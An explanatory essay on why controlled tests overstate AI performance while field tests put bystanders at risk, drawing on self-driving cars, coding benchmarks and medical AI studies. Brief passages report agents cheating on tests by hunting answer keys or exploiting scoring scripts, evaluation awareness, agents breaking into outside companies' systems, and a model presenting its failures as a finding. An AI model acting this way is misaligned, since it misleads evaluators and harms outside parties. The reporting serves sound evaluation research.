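# Testing AI Systems: Why Controlled Tests Overstate Performance and Field Tests Endanger Bystanders

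## Two ways to test an AI system and the fault in each

Testing an AI system means running it on a set of cases and recording how it does, usually to decide whether it is ready for use. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argues that prediction is central to testing, because anyone who calls a system fit for purpose is predicting how it will do on new cases. Testers can gather evidence for that prediction under controlled conditions or in the field.

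In a *controlled test*, the tester sets the cases, the surroundings and the scoring, so that a failure should hurt nobody outside the test. A *benchmark* is a controlled test used to compare AI systems on a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. A *field test* tries an unproven system where its makers intend it to be used, among people or systems outside the test. Those outsiders are *bystanders* if the test can harm them and they neither run it nor agreed to join it. *Exposure* is the amount of use in which harm could occur. Testers count it in miles for a car, patients for a diagnostic tool, and runs for an AI agent (a model that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line).

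Controlled tests tend to overstate how well an AI system performs in use. Field tests expose bystanders to a system that may not be safe. Self-driving cars illustrate both faults well, because developers test the same car both ways.

### From simulator to track to road

An *automated driving system* is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle without continuous human control. Its makers typically test it first in a simulator, then on a closed track and finally on public roads. In June 2026, a United Nations vehicle-standards forum adopted global rules that require evidence from "simulation, track testing, and real-world trials", according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The robotaxi company Waymo combines all three. In *Written Testimony* to a US Senate committee, its chief safety officer, Peña (2026), explained that no single method captures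 the whole of a system's safety.

The simulator uses software to model the road, the traffic, the sensors and the car's response to its brakes and steering. A developer can create a rare danger, repeat it with small changes of speed or distance, and run the variations in parallel. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that suddenly cuts across three lanes of a freeway. The company also found that replaying recorded drives is not enough. A replay is an *open-loop* test, in which the system responds to a fixed recording, so the recorded traffic does not react if the car swerves. In a *closed-loop* test, the system's actions change what it encounters next.

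Testing a car in a simulator puts no bystanders at risk, but every part of the simulated world is an approximation. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between a simulated run and the matching real one the *reality gap*. Developers can replace simulated parts with real ones, one at a time. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, a physical component, such as the car's control computer, receives simulated inputs. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real car drives while some or all of its surroundings are virtual.

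A closed-track test puts a complete, real car in staged traffic. *Conducting the Mcity ABC Test* (Peng, 2020) describes the method used at Mcity, a University of Michigan test facility. The tester chooses from a list of 50 scenarios, picking those the car could meet where it will operate, such as a vehicle cutting in or a pedestrian crossing. The tester then grades the possible cases within each scenario, mainly by how hard the car would have to brake. Cases that need up to about 0.23 g (23% of the acceleration of gravity) are easy, those up to 0.41 g are moderate, and those up to 0.65 g are hard. The tester excludes cases above 0.65 g as impossible and cases in which the car need not react as trivial. In the test, a second vehicle or a dummy on a low moving platform reaches the meeting point exactly when planned.

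Track tests have two other uses. Waymo (2020) checks its simulator by rerunning scenarios on the track that its cars have already passed in simulation. Developers also use the track to show that a human can take over from the system, which AustriaTech's *Code of Practice* sets as the minimum result to reach on private ground. The people at risk are the track crew and anyone in the cars, all of whom have knowingly accepted the risk.

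A controlled test does not always produce the danger it is meant to stage, though. When Waymo ran standard collision-avoidance tests, its car slowed early for parked cars and junctions on the track, so the planned conflict never arose. The testers had to change the set-up, for instance by using a larger lead vehicle that the car's sensors could not see over.

On public roads, the car meets traffic that no tester scripted, which is much of the reason to test there. The Brake Report's *New Assessment and Testing Methodology for Vehicle Type Approval (3 of 3)* lists, among the purposes of a road drive, showing that the developer has not tuned the system to particular test scenarios. But road testing also exposes road users to the same failures that the testers are trying to find, as Lambertenghi and colleagues observe. A *safety driver* often sits in the car to watch the automated driving system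 and take over when it errs. Even so, cyclists, pedestrians and other motorists share the risk without having agreed to it. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

### The gap between a test score and performance in use

The tester chooses the cases and the marking rule, and a test score is the average result. Performance in use is also an average, but it covers the cases that arise in practice, and each result matters for its consequences.

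Some notation makes the difference exact. Suppose cases of kind *x* make up a share *q(x)* of the test and a share *p(x)* of what the system meets in use. Let *s(x)* be the average mark that the system gets on such cases under test, and *v(x)* the average worth, on the same scale, of what comes of them in use. With Σ meaning a sum over all kinds of case,

test score − performance in use = Σ *q(x)·s(x)* − Σ *p(x)·v(x)*

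Adding and subtracting Σ *p(x)·s(x)* splits this gap into two parts:

Σ [*q(x)* − *p(x)*]·*s(x)* + Σ *p(x)*·[*s(x)* − *v(x)*]

The sum on the left comes from the mix of cases, and the sum on the right comes from cases whose test score exceeds their value in use. That excess comes from the scoring, the people involved, and the system's own behaviour under test. Burden describes AI evaluation with similar ingredients (a task, its instances, the distribution the tester draws them from, and the expected result on each). *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to cars, to measure the crash rate averaged over naturally occurring traffic.

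Changing the mix of test cases can change a system's score substantially, even if the system stays the same. Peng largely lets the tester choose the proportions of easy, moderate and hard cases, as long as every car gets the same mix, and suggests either equal thirds or a half, a third and a sixth. A car that passed every easy and moderate case but failed every hard one would score 67% with the first mix and 83% with the second. Testers also leave out cases they never thought of, which may be ordinary. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of autonomous-vehicle crashes happened with no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand.

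Scoring rules can treat unequal consequences as equal. The crash rate that Liu and colleagues calculate counts a dented bumper and a death as one crash each, so they recommend reporting crash types and severity beside it. A rule that checks only for collisions also ignores what Peng calls roadmanship, which means driving as other road users expect. A car that brakes harshly for no visible reason can pass every collision test on the track and still be a hazard to whoever is behind it. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco object to composite scores on similar grounds, because a single number can hide that a model has improved sharply in one respect and got worse in another.

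Then there are the people. A tester who runs the system alone cannot observe what users do with its output. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, take misinformation as their example. Tests of a model by itself can show how likely it is to produce false statements. Whether those statements deceive anyone depends on who is using the system, in what setting, and whether the application labels machine-made content clearly. Users can shift the result in either direction, since an attentive one catches errors and a trusting one acts on them. Other road users matter in the same way. Peng, trying to explain why early automated vehicles were in more crashes than human-driven ones, lists as one possibility that human drivers had begun to bully them. (The picture has changed since: Peña reports that Waymo's cars are in about a fifth as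 many injury-causing crashes as human drivers over the same mileage.)

The system's behaviour may also change under test. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and altered the car's performance until the test ended. Gasser and colleagues think AI developers could do something similar on purpose, but they worry more that a model can come to optimise for test conditions without anyone directing it to. They point to evidence that leading models can show *evaluation awareness*, meaning that a model identifies its situation as a test, rightly or wrongly.

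Each of these sources of error can push results in either direction, so controlled tests only tend to overstate performance. A simulator that is milder than reality creates false confidence, but Lambertenghi and colleagues also describe false alarms, in which a failure in simulation does not recur in the real car. A track session full of hard cases makes a car look worse than ordinary traffic would, because such cases are rarer on the road. In the data Peng draws on, which cover 107 drivers and more than 110,000 miles, drivers who were slowing down stayed below 0.41 g, the lower edge of the hard class, 99.9% of the time.

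Controlled tests tend to overstate performance largely because of how developers use the results. Engineers investigate false alarms and eventually recognize them as false, but they have no reason to investigate failures that the test never produces, so those failures stay in the system until release. Repeated repairs against the same test remove the failures it can reveal and leave the rest. Deliberate tuning adds to the overstatement. Peng notes that companies that know the exact test conditions in advance are more likely to work on passing than on driving well.

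### Expected harm to bystanders

A field test closes much of the gap, because the cases, the people and the consequences are real. The price is risk to bystanders, and four factors multiply to give its size:

expected harm to bystanders = exposure × failures per unit of exposure × share of failures nobody catches × average severity

A failure here means an error that would harm a bystander if no one stepped in, and severity is the average harm from the failures no one catches. Whether someone catches a failure depends on the safety driver, any emergency stop, and sometimes the bystander's own reflexes. Hidalgo, Luján and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendations for European framework for testing on public roads*, rate the risk of a planned road test by similar factors: severity, probability of exposure, and controllability.

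Because the factors multiply, reducing any one of them to zero removes the harm, as a simulator does with exposure. Expanding a test programme can also outweigh improvements in the system. A car that fails a tenth as often but drives a hundred times as far does ten times the harm, other things being equal. The share of failures that nobody catches may also rise as the failure rate falls, because a safety driver who has seen few errors may watch less closely.

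An example with invented numbers connects this product to the gap in test scores. Suppose a car meets one other road user per mile. Most encounters are ordinary, and the car never gets those wrong. Others are awkward, such as when a van half hides a pedestrian, and the car gets one in a hundred of those wrong. Awkward encounters make up 1% of the total in the developer's simulator and 10% on the city's streets. The car therefore succeeds in 99.99% of encounters in the simulator and 99.9% on the street, a difference few people would notice on a chart. The developer plans 100,000 miles of road testing with a safety driver who misses one failure in fifty, and one in ten of the missed failures seriously injures a bystander.

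| Invented example: 100,000 test miles | Forecast from the simulator | On the street |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 10 | 100 |
| Failures nobody catches | 0.2 | 2 |
| Expected serious injuries | 0.02 | 0.2 |

The developer has planned for one serious injury in every fifty programmes of this size, but the true figure is one in five. An optimistic test score first leads the developer to underestimate the danger of the road test, and later misleads the people who buy the car.

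### The dilemma

A more realistic test usually involves people or systems that it can harm, but excluding them removes part of what the tester set out to measure.

Track tests leave out much of how people behave in traffic. Mcity's dummy pedestrian reaches the conflict point on schedule whatever the car does. In the cut-in scenario of Liu and colleagues, the other vehicle holds a constant speed and, once it has started to move across, does not react to the car. They assume this to make the test easy to run with physical vehicles. Real drivers and pedestrians hesitate, wave each other through, misjudge and change their minds. Testing how the car copes with that behavior requires putting it among real people, who could be killed.

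Road tests involve the same trade-off. A safety driver reduces the share of failures that nobody catches, but each takeover ends the observation, so no one learns what the car would have done next. Waymo holds that a driving system matures only when it is solely responsible for the driving, because human supervision and simulation both hide problems in some situations. The company sells driverless rides and has an interest in that conclusion, but the point about takeovers doesn't depend on it.

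When an AI agent is tested, the bystanders are mostly organisations with computers on the internet. An agent in a sealed practice network meets no real administrators, customers or defences. Connecting it to the internet exposes it to all three, but also lets it do real damage. In 2026, agents under test broke into the systems of outside companies.

Developers can make controlled tests more realistic in some ways without endangering bystanders, such as by building better sensor models or keeping the test cases secret. Liu and colleagues fit their simulated traffic to records of human driving, make dangerous encounters far more common than they are in life, and then weight each result by how often such an encounter occurs naturally. If the traffic model is right, this corrects for the unnatural mix of cases. But the model has to be checked against real traffic, and Lambertenghi and colleagues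 caution that real-world content in a simulation does not by itself establish that simulated and physical tests would give the same result, so someone still has to compare the two using a real car.

The dilemma is hardest to escape when the harm is rare. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite an estimate that a driving system would need to travel hundreds of millions of kilometres on the road to show with statistical confidence that its fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers. If the system is worse than its makers hope, people will die during a road test long enough to settle the matter.

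## Why benchmark scores run ahead of performance in use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evaluation gap" in which a system's performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the real world. A benchmark score can be too high because the test cases are easier than real ones. The system may also have seen the answers in training or found a shortcut, its developers may have tuned it to that test, or an automatic marker may accept work that a user would reject.

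### Cleaner and easier cases

Benchmark designers favour tasks with a complete brief, all the necessary files and an answer that a program can check. Office work rarely comes like this. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three benchmarks of paid digital work and found that even these consist of well-defined, fairly self-contained tasks. They expect AI to become more useful as scores rise, but a high score would not mean that AI could do the whole job.

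Suppose a system succeeds on 95% of routine cases and 50% of hard ones. If 10% of the benchmark cases are hard, the system scores 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%. If 40% of the cases in use are hard, it succeeds on 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%. Its failure rate more than doubles, from 9.5% to 23%. The 13.5-point drop equals the difference in the share of hard cases (0.3) times the difference in success rate between routine and hard cases (45 points).

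The same arithmetic shows how a benchmark can steer developers towards the wrong improvement.

| Success on routine and hard cases | Benchmark score (10% hard) | Success in use (40% hard) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 50% | 90.5% | 77% | 13.5 |
| 100% and 50% | 95% | 80% | 15 |
| 95% and 80% | 93.5% | 89% | 4.5 |

Perfecting the routine cases gives the best benchmark score in the table. Users would gain far more from the system in the last row.

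Coding agents' success rates can vary widely between kinds of work. OpenAI estimates that its own agents succeed without human help on 79% of jobs that involve monitoring a training run, but on only 25% of jobs that involve writing the code that runs finished models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

These figures also allow a rough comparison with a benchmark. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports each model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the time horizons of public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. Yet inside OpenAI in October, agents finished only 46% of the tasks that would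 take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) estimates that the METR-style time horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal one when the required success rate is 80%. That ratio is uncertain because Naam inferred the METR side from a different index of ability, and because an employee stepping in to help an agent doesn't prove that the agent would have failed alone. OpenAI does accept that there is a gap. It found that its models do worse on tasks set by its employees than on METR's original, more checkable ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), though performance on the employees' tasks is rising quickly. In March 2026 the two internal figures were 23% and 13%.

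### Test items in the training data

When a model is trained on text from the internet, that text may include the benchmark and its answers. This *contamination* raises the model's score on the published items but not on new items of the same kind, so testers can detect it by writing new ones. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang and colleagues wrote more than a thousand school arithmetic problems to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a popular benchmark. Some models scored as much as 8 points lower on the new problems, though the leading models of the time lost very little. The models most likely to reproduce the old problems word for word tended to lose more.

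Benchmarks made from public software projects are especially prone to contamination, because the original programmers' solutions are online. The best-known example, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 real issues from open-source projects. For each one, the AI system must change the project's code so that a set of automatic tests passes. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that, because of contamination and design faults, the benchmark's scores no longer meaningfully measured software ability. OpenAI had advised developers to switch to a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice after auditing the successor's tasks.

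### Shortcuts that work only on the test

A system can also learn a pattern that gives right answers on the test for the wrong reason. Stanford HAI's *Grading on a Curve?* (2020) recounts how, in early 2018, systems from Microsoft and Alibaba scored slightly higher than people on a Stanford test of reading comprehension. Such systems relied heavily on which words stood near each other. Robin Jia and Percy Liang of Stanford showed this by adding one irrelevant but confusing sentence to each passage. The average score across sixteen systems fell from 75% to 36%, while human readers' scores fell much less.

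Today's AI agents can take shortcuts of another kind, because they can act on the test itself. An agent that has to make a program pass its tests may hunt for the answer key or exploit a flaw in the scoring script. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gives the figures. If cheating attempts count as failures, the model's time horizon is 11.3 hours. If they count as successes, it is more than 270 hours, which is beyond the range in which METR trusts its own test. A user who wants working software should care about the lower figure. (Evaluation awareness can distort scores too, even when a model breaks no rules.)

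### Repeated tuning against the same test

Developers can fit a system to a test without training it on the test items, by trying many versions and keeping the one with the best score. Suppose twenty versions would each get 60% of an endless supply of questions right. On a benchmark of 500 questions, luck moves each score up or down by about 2.2 points (the standard deviation, √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500)). If each version's luck is independent, the best of the twenty will score about 64% on average, but it will still average 60% on new questions. In practice the versions tend to get the same questions right, which shrinks the effect. Some developers do test this many versions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tried 27 variants on a public chatbot leaderboard before it released its Llama 4 models.

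The classic check on tuning comes from image recognition. By 2019, researchers had been competing for years on the same test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set than on the original.

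Tuning does not fit the details of this drop. If years of competition had fitted the models to the old images, newer models should have improved less on the new images than on the old. They improved slightly more, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder, even though the team had matched the original procedure. Engstrom and colleagues (2020) later traced most of the drop to a statistical bias in how the team had matched the two sets, which left under 4 points unexplained. The best-known drop in benchmark accuracy is therefore mainly evidence about case mix, and it suggests that tuning had done less damage than many researchers feared.

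### Automatic marking and human judgement

Software tests check only what their writers thought to check. A project's *maintainers*, who decide which changes to merge into its code, also want a change to be readable, follow the project's conventions and leave everything else working. METR first compared the two standards in August 2025, on 18 tasks from large open-source projects. An agent using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests on 38% of them. METR's staff reviewed the code and judged none of it ready to merge as it stood.

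METR (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale in March, this time with real maintainers. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. METR counted a change as rejected if it failed the automatic tests. It included the human-written changes to allow for the maintainers' own inconsistency. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided every AI acceptance rate by 0.68. An acceptance rate of 34%, for example, would become 50%.

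After that correction, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 points below the automatic score. Without it, the difference was 35 points. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of these changes had only poor style, but others broke other code or did not fix the issue. When METR asked instead whether each change was at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, scores were still about half the automatic ones.

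The size of the gap is better established than whether it is growing or shrinking. Maintainer acceptance seemed to be improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score, but this difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only the models that had led the field at their release. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the 24-point figure describes models more than a year old, and newer ones may do better or worse.

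Automatic tests can also be faulty. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, AI agents examined suspect tasks, and five software engineers independently reviewed each one. The company estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. Some tests rejected correct solutions for not matching details that the instructions never mentioned. Others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers identified weak checking as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%.

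Models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, solving every sound task would give a score of only about 70%, so at least ten of those 80 points must come from broken tasks. A few of the ten may come from good solutions that happened to match an over-strict test, but incomplete fixes and remembered answers would raise the score in the same way.

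### Paid work, judged by people

The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark developed jointly by the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, uses human evaluators instead of automatic marking. It consists of freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, product design and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the developers collected 550 projects from professionals on the freelance platform Upwork and kept 240, each with the client's brief, the input files and the work the professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*.

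At launch, the best agent scored 2.5%. Evaluators found 45.6% of failed projects amateurish and 35.7% incomplete, and a project could be both. By July 2026 the leading score was 15.8%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, compared with 21.3% for its Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026).

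On this measure, the share of projects that the best system completed acceptably rose from one in forty to two in five in about a year. Most projects still fail, though, and the index leaves out work that involves talking to the client or waiting months for results, so even these projects are tidier than a freelancer's usual work.

The index also shows what happens when developers try to automate the marking. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The team tuned the judge's threshold on four older models until its overall pass rate matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. It then ran the judge on two models it had not used for tuning:

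| Model | Pass rate from human evaluators | Pass rate from the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help to track progress, but it accepted more than twice as much work as it should have. For example, one project required GPT-5.5 to produce a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom from a 3D model. It delivered a crude 3D model and an attractive picture made with an image generator instead of from the model. A marker can notice the fake only by opening the 3D file in the right program and looking around, a kind of task AI agents are still bad at.

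Partial credit can also mislead. The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the work with the checklists it would apply to an employee. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, October 2026). Yet Epoch would have rejected their work on every task or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a discovery about the models it was studying. A marker could give credit for most of the steps in that experiment and still have to discard its conclusion.

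Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models tested in a later round, including those two, met the standard for employees. Epoch's choice of tasks made the test a little harder than it sounds. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it well enough on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If testers remove each task once AI can do it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that AI fails.

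Judgement is still a weak point for AI models, but it is improving. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. On the same kind of task, though, newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

### Whether the user saves time

Even acceptable AI work may save its user no time if it takes enough prompting, checking and repair. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced developers work on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. METR later pointed out that leading models of the period could complete 40–52% of SWE-bench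 Verified on their own, but the maintainers' rejections make the slowdown slightly less surprising.

That slowdown is no longer a good guide to current tools. In February 2026, METR reported a follow-up trial with newer models. Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, though the range of uncertainty ran from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took about 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because some developers had refused to join rather than work without AI, and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted it. The trial therefore missed many of the cases in which AI helps most.

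A small, more recent METR experiment points to the same trend. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster. METR randomly assigned them either the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone had AI, the experiment doesn't measure how much time AI saves compared with working without it. The task also had one clear number to improve, which suits AI better than most work does. But the result suggests that better models now save their users time, at least on tasks like this.

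### When a benchmark understates ability

A benchmark score measures a model together with its prompt, tools, budget and time limit. If any of these is inadequate, the model can score below its ability. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) reported that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems raised an OpenAI model's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7%. Current models reason at length without being told to, so that sentence matters less now, but an agent's tools and budget can still make a large difference.

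The rise in the Remote Labor Index from 2.5% to 15.8% partly reflects better test conditions, which changed along with the models. For the launch, Scale Labs gave each agent at most $30 per project and a standard set of tools. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety was running each model in its maker's coding software, on a computer with more than 30 professional programs, for up to 24 hours. The budget was $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. A second agent also criticised each draft as a demanding client would, and the first revised its work until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out. The team found that this loop improved results.

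METR's study of maintainers has a similar limitation. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems with style and project conventions, so it does not treat the 24-point gap as a limit on what the models can do.

Benchmarks can also run out of difficult tasks. METR (2026) explained in its February progress report that most of the tasks behind its original time horizons took people eight hours or less. Once a model can do nearly all of them, the test cannot show how much more the model can do, which is one reason METR has since added longer tasks.

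How generous the conditions should be depends on what the tester wants to know. A company deciding whether to buy an AI tool needs a test with the budget and prompts its staff will use, and a score from a $150 run with a built-in critic may overstate how well the tool will work for them. A tester looking for a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer systems, needs the strongest set-up available. Success proves that the model has the ability, but a model that fails may just have lacked time or the right tools, which someone else may later supply.

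## How results change when patients and clinicians use the system

A medical AI system usually advises a patient, a nurse or a doctor, who then decides what to do. Researchers can therefore test the system twice on the same cases, once by itself and once with a person relying on it. Because the cases are the same, any drop in the second result comes from how people and the system work together.

### Medical chatbots in the hands of the public

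Bean, Payne and colleagues describe a randomised trial in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. (LLMs, or large language models, are the type of AI behind chatbots.) Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They revised each one until they agreed on the best of five courses of action: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms, and the team combined their lists into an answer key.

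The team then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge. The team asked participants to imagine they were the patient in up to two scenarios each. For each scenario, they chose a course of action and named the conditions behind the choice, which gave 600 responses per group.

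When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course about as often as these participants, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the participants using the models named one, nearly half of the control group would have done so.

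The transcripts show two places where information went missing.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The first loss, about 26 points on average, occurred as users described their symptoms to the model. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with an incomplete account of the symptoms, and only seven of those 16 users added more symptoms later. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's answer could be. The models also made mistakes. Two users described symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) in very similar words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a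 dark room.

The second loss, of at least 34 points, occurred when participants left correct suggestions out of their final answers, which they often did. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. Some of this loss may come from the shorter lists, since each extra condition is another chance to include a correct one.

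All three models are now more than two years old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but don't know whether real users would benefit. The participants were also not ill. A real patient knows the symptoms firsthand, which might help, but may also be frightened or in pain.

### Why exam questions and simulated patients missed the problem

Neither of two common, cheaper tests would have predicted these results. The first used 236 multiple-choice questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually passed. In 56 of 60 comparisons, the model's benchmark score was higher than the score of participants who used it, and in several cases the model scored above 80% while participants scored below 20%. The benchmark scores were also largely uncorrelated with participants' results, so a developer could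 not have predicted those results by subtracting a fixed amount from the benchmark scores.

Exam questions leave out both steps where the conversations broke down. The question writer has already selected the relevant symptoms and put them in medical language, and the marker reads the model's answer directly. The model doesn't have to elicit missing symptoms or convince a user that one suggestion is more likely than another.

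For the second test, the researchers replaced each participant with another language model that played the patient. These simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. They named conditions less often than the models did alone, but the drop was much smaller than with real participants. They also varied less than real participants. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose the wrong one.

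Simulated patients also poorly predicted which scenarios real participants would find difficult. In scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher at choosing a course of action, real participants scored only 2 to 3 points higher. The two groups' scores for naming conditions showed no relationship. Bean and colleagues therefore recommend testing with real users before release.

### Rejected photographs in Thai eye clinics

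Trained staff can also get less benefit from a system than its laboratory results suggest. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied nurses at 11 Thai clinics who used a Google system to screen for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients to screen and 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and could wait ten weeks for a specialist to read the images. Google's system could produce a result within ten minutes and was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory.

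The designers had set the system to reject photographs too poor to read reliably. Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. The system also had to upload each photograph, which took a long time on a slow connection. One nurse described patients who had been waiting since 6 a.m. while the clinic got through ten people in two hours. Some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because a referral could involve travel and cost, according to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*.

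A laboratory accuracy figure leaves out the patients who get no reading. If a system rejects 20% of images and reads 90% of the rest correctly, only 72% of patients get a correct result.

The system seems to have read usable photographs about as well in Thailand as in the laboratory. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) reported 94.7% accuracy for sight-threatening disease in a prospective study of 7,651 patients in the national screening programme. Specialists checked every image as a precaution. But quality thresholds excluded 8% to 39% of images in the Thai programme, according to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*.

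Google's researchers eased the problem without changing the model. They had eye specialists review each rejected image alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

### Sepsis alerts that told clinicians little

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked it against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

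The Michigan team measured the model's *area under the curve*, which is the chance that it scores a random patient who develops sepsis above a random patient who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the team found 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%) while flagging 18% of all patients, according to NHLBI, a US government health institute. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case.

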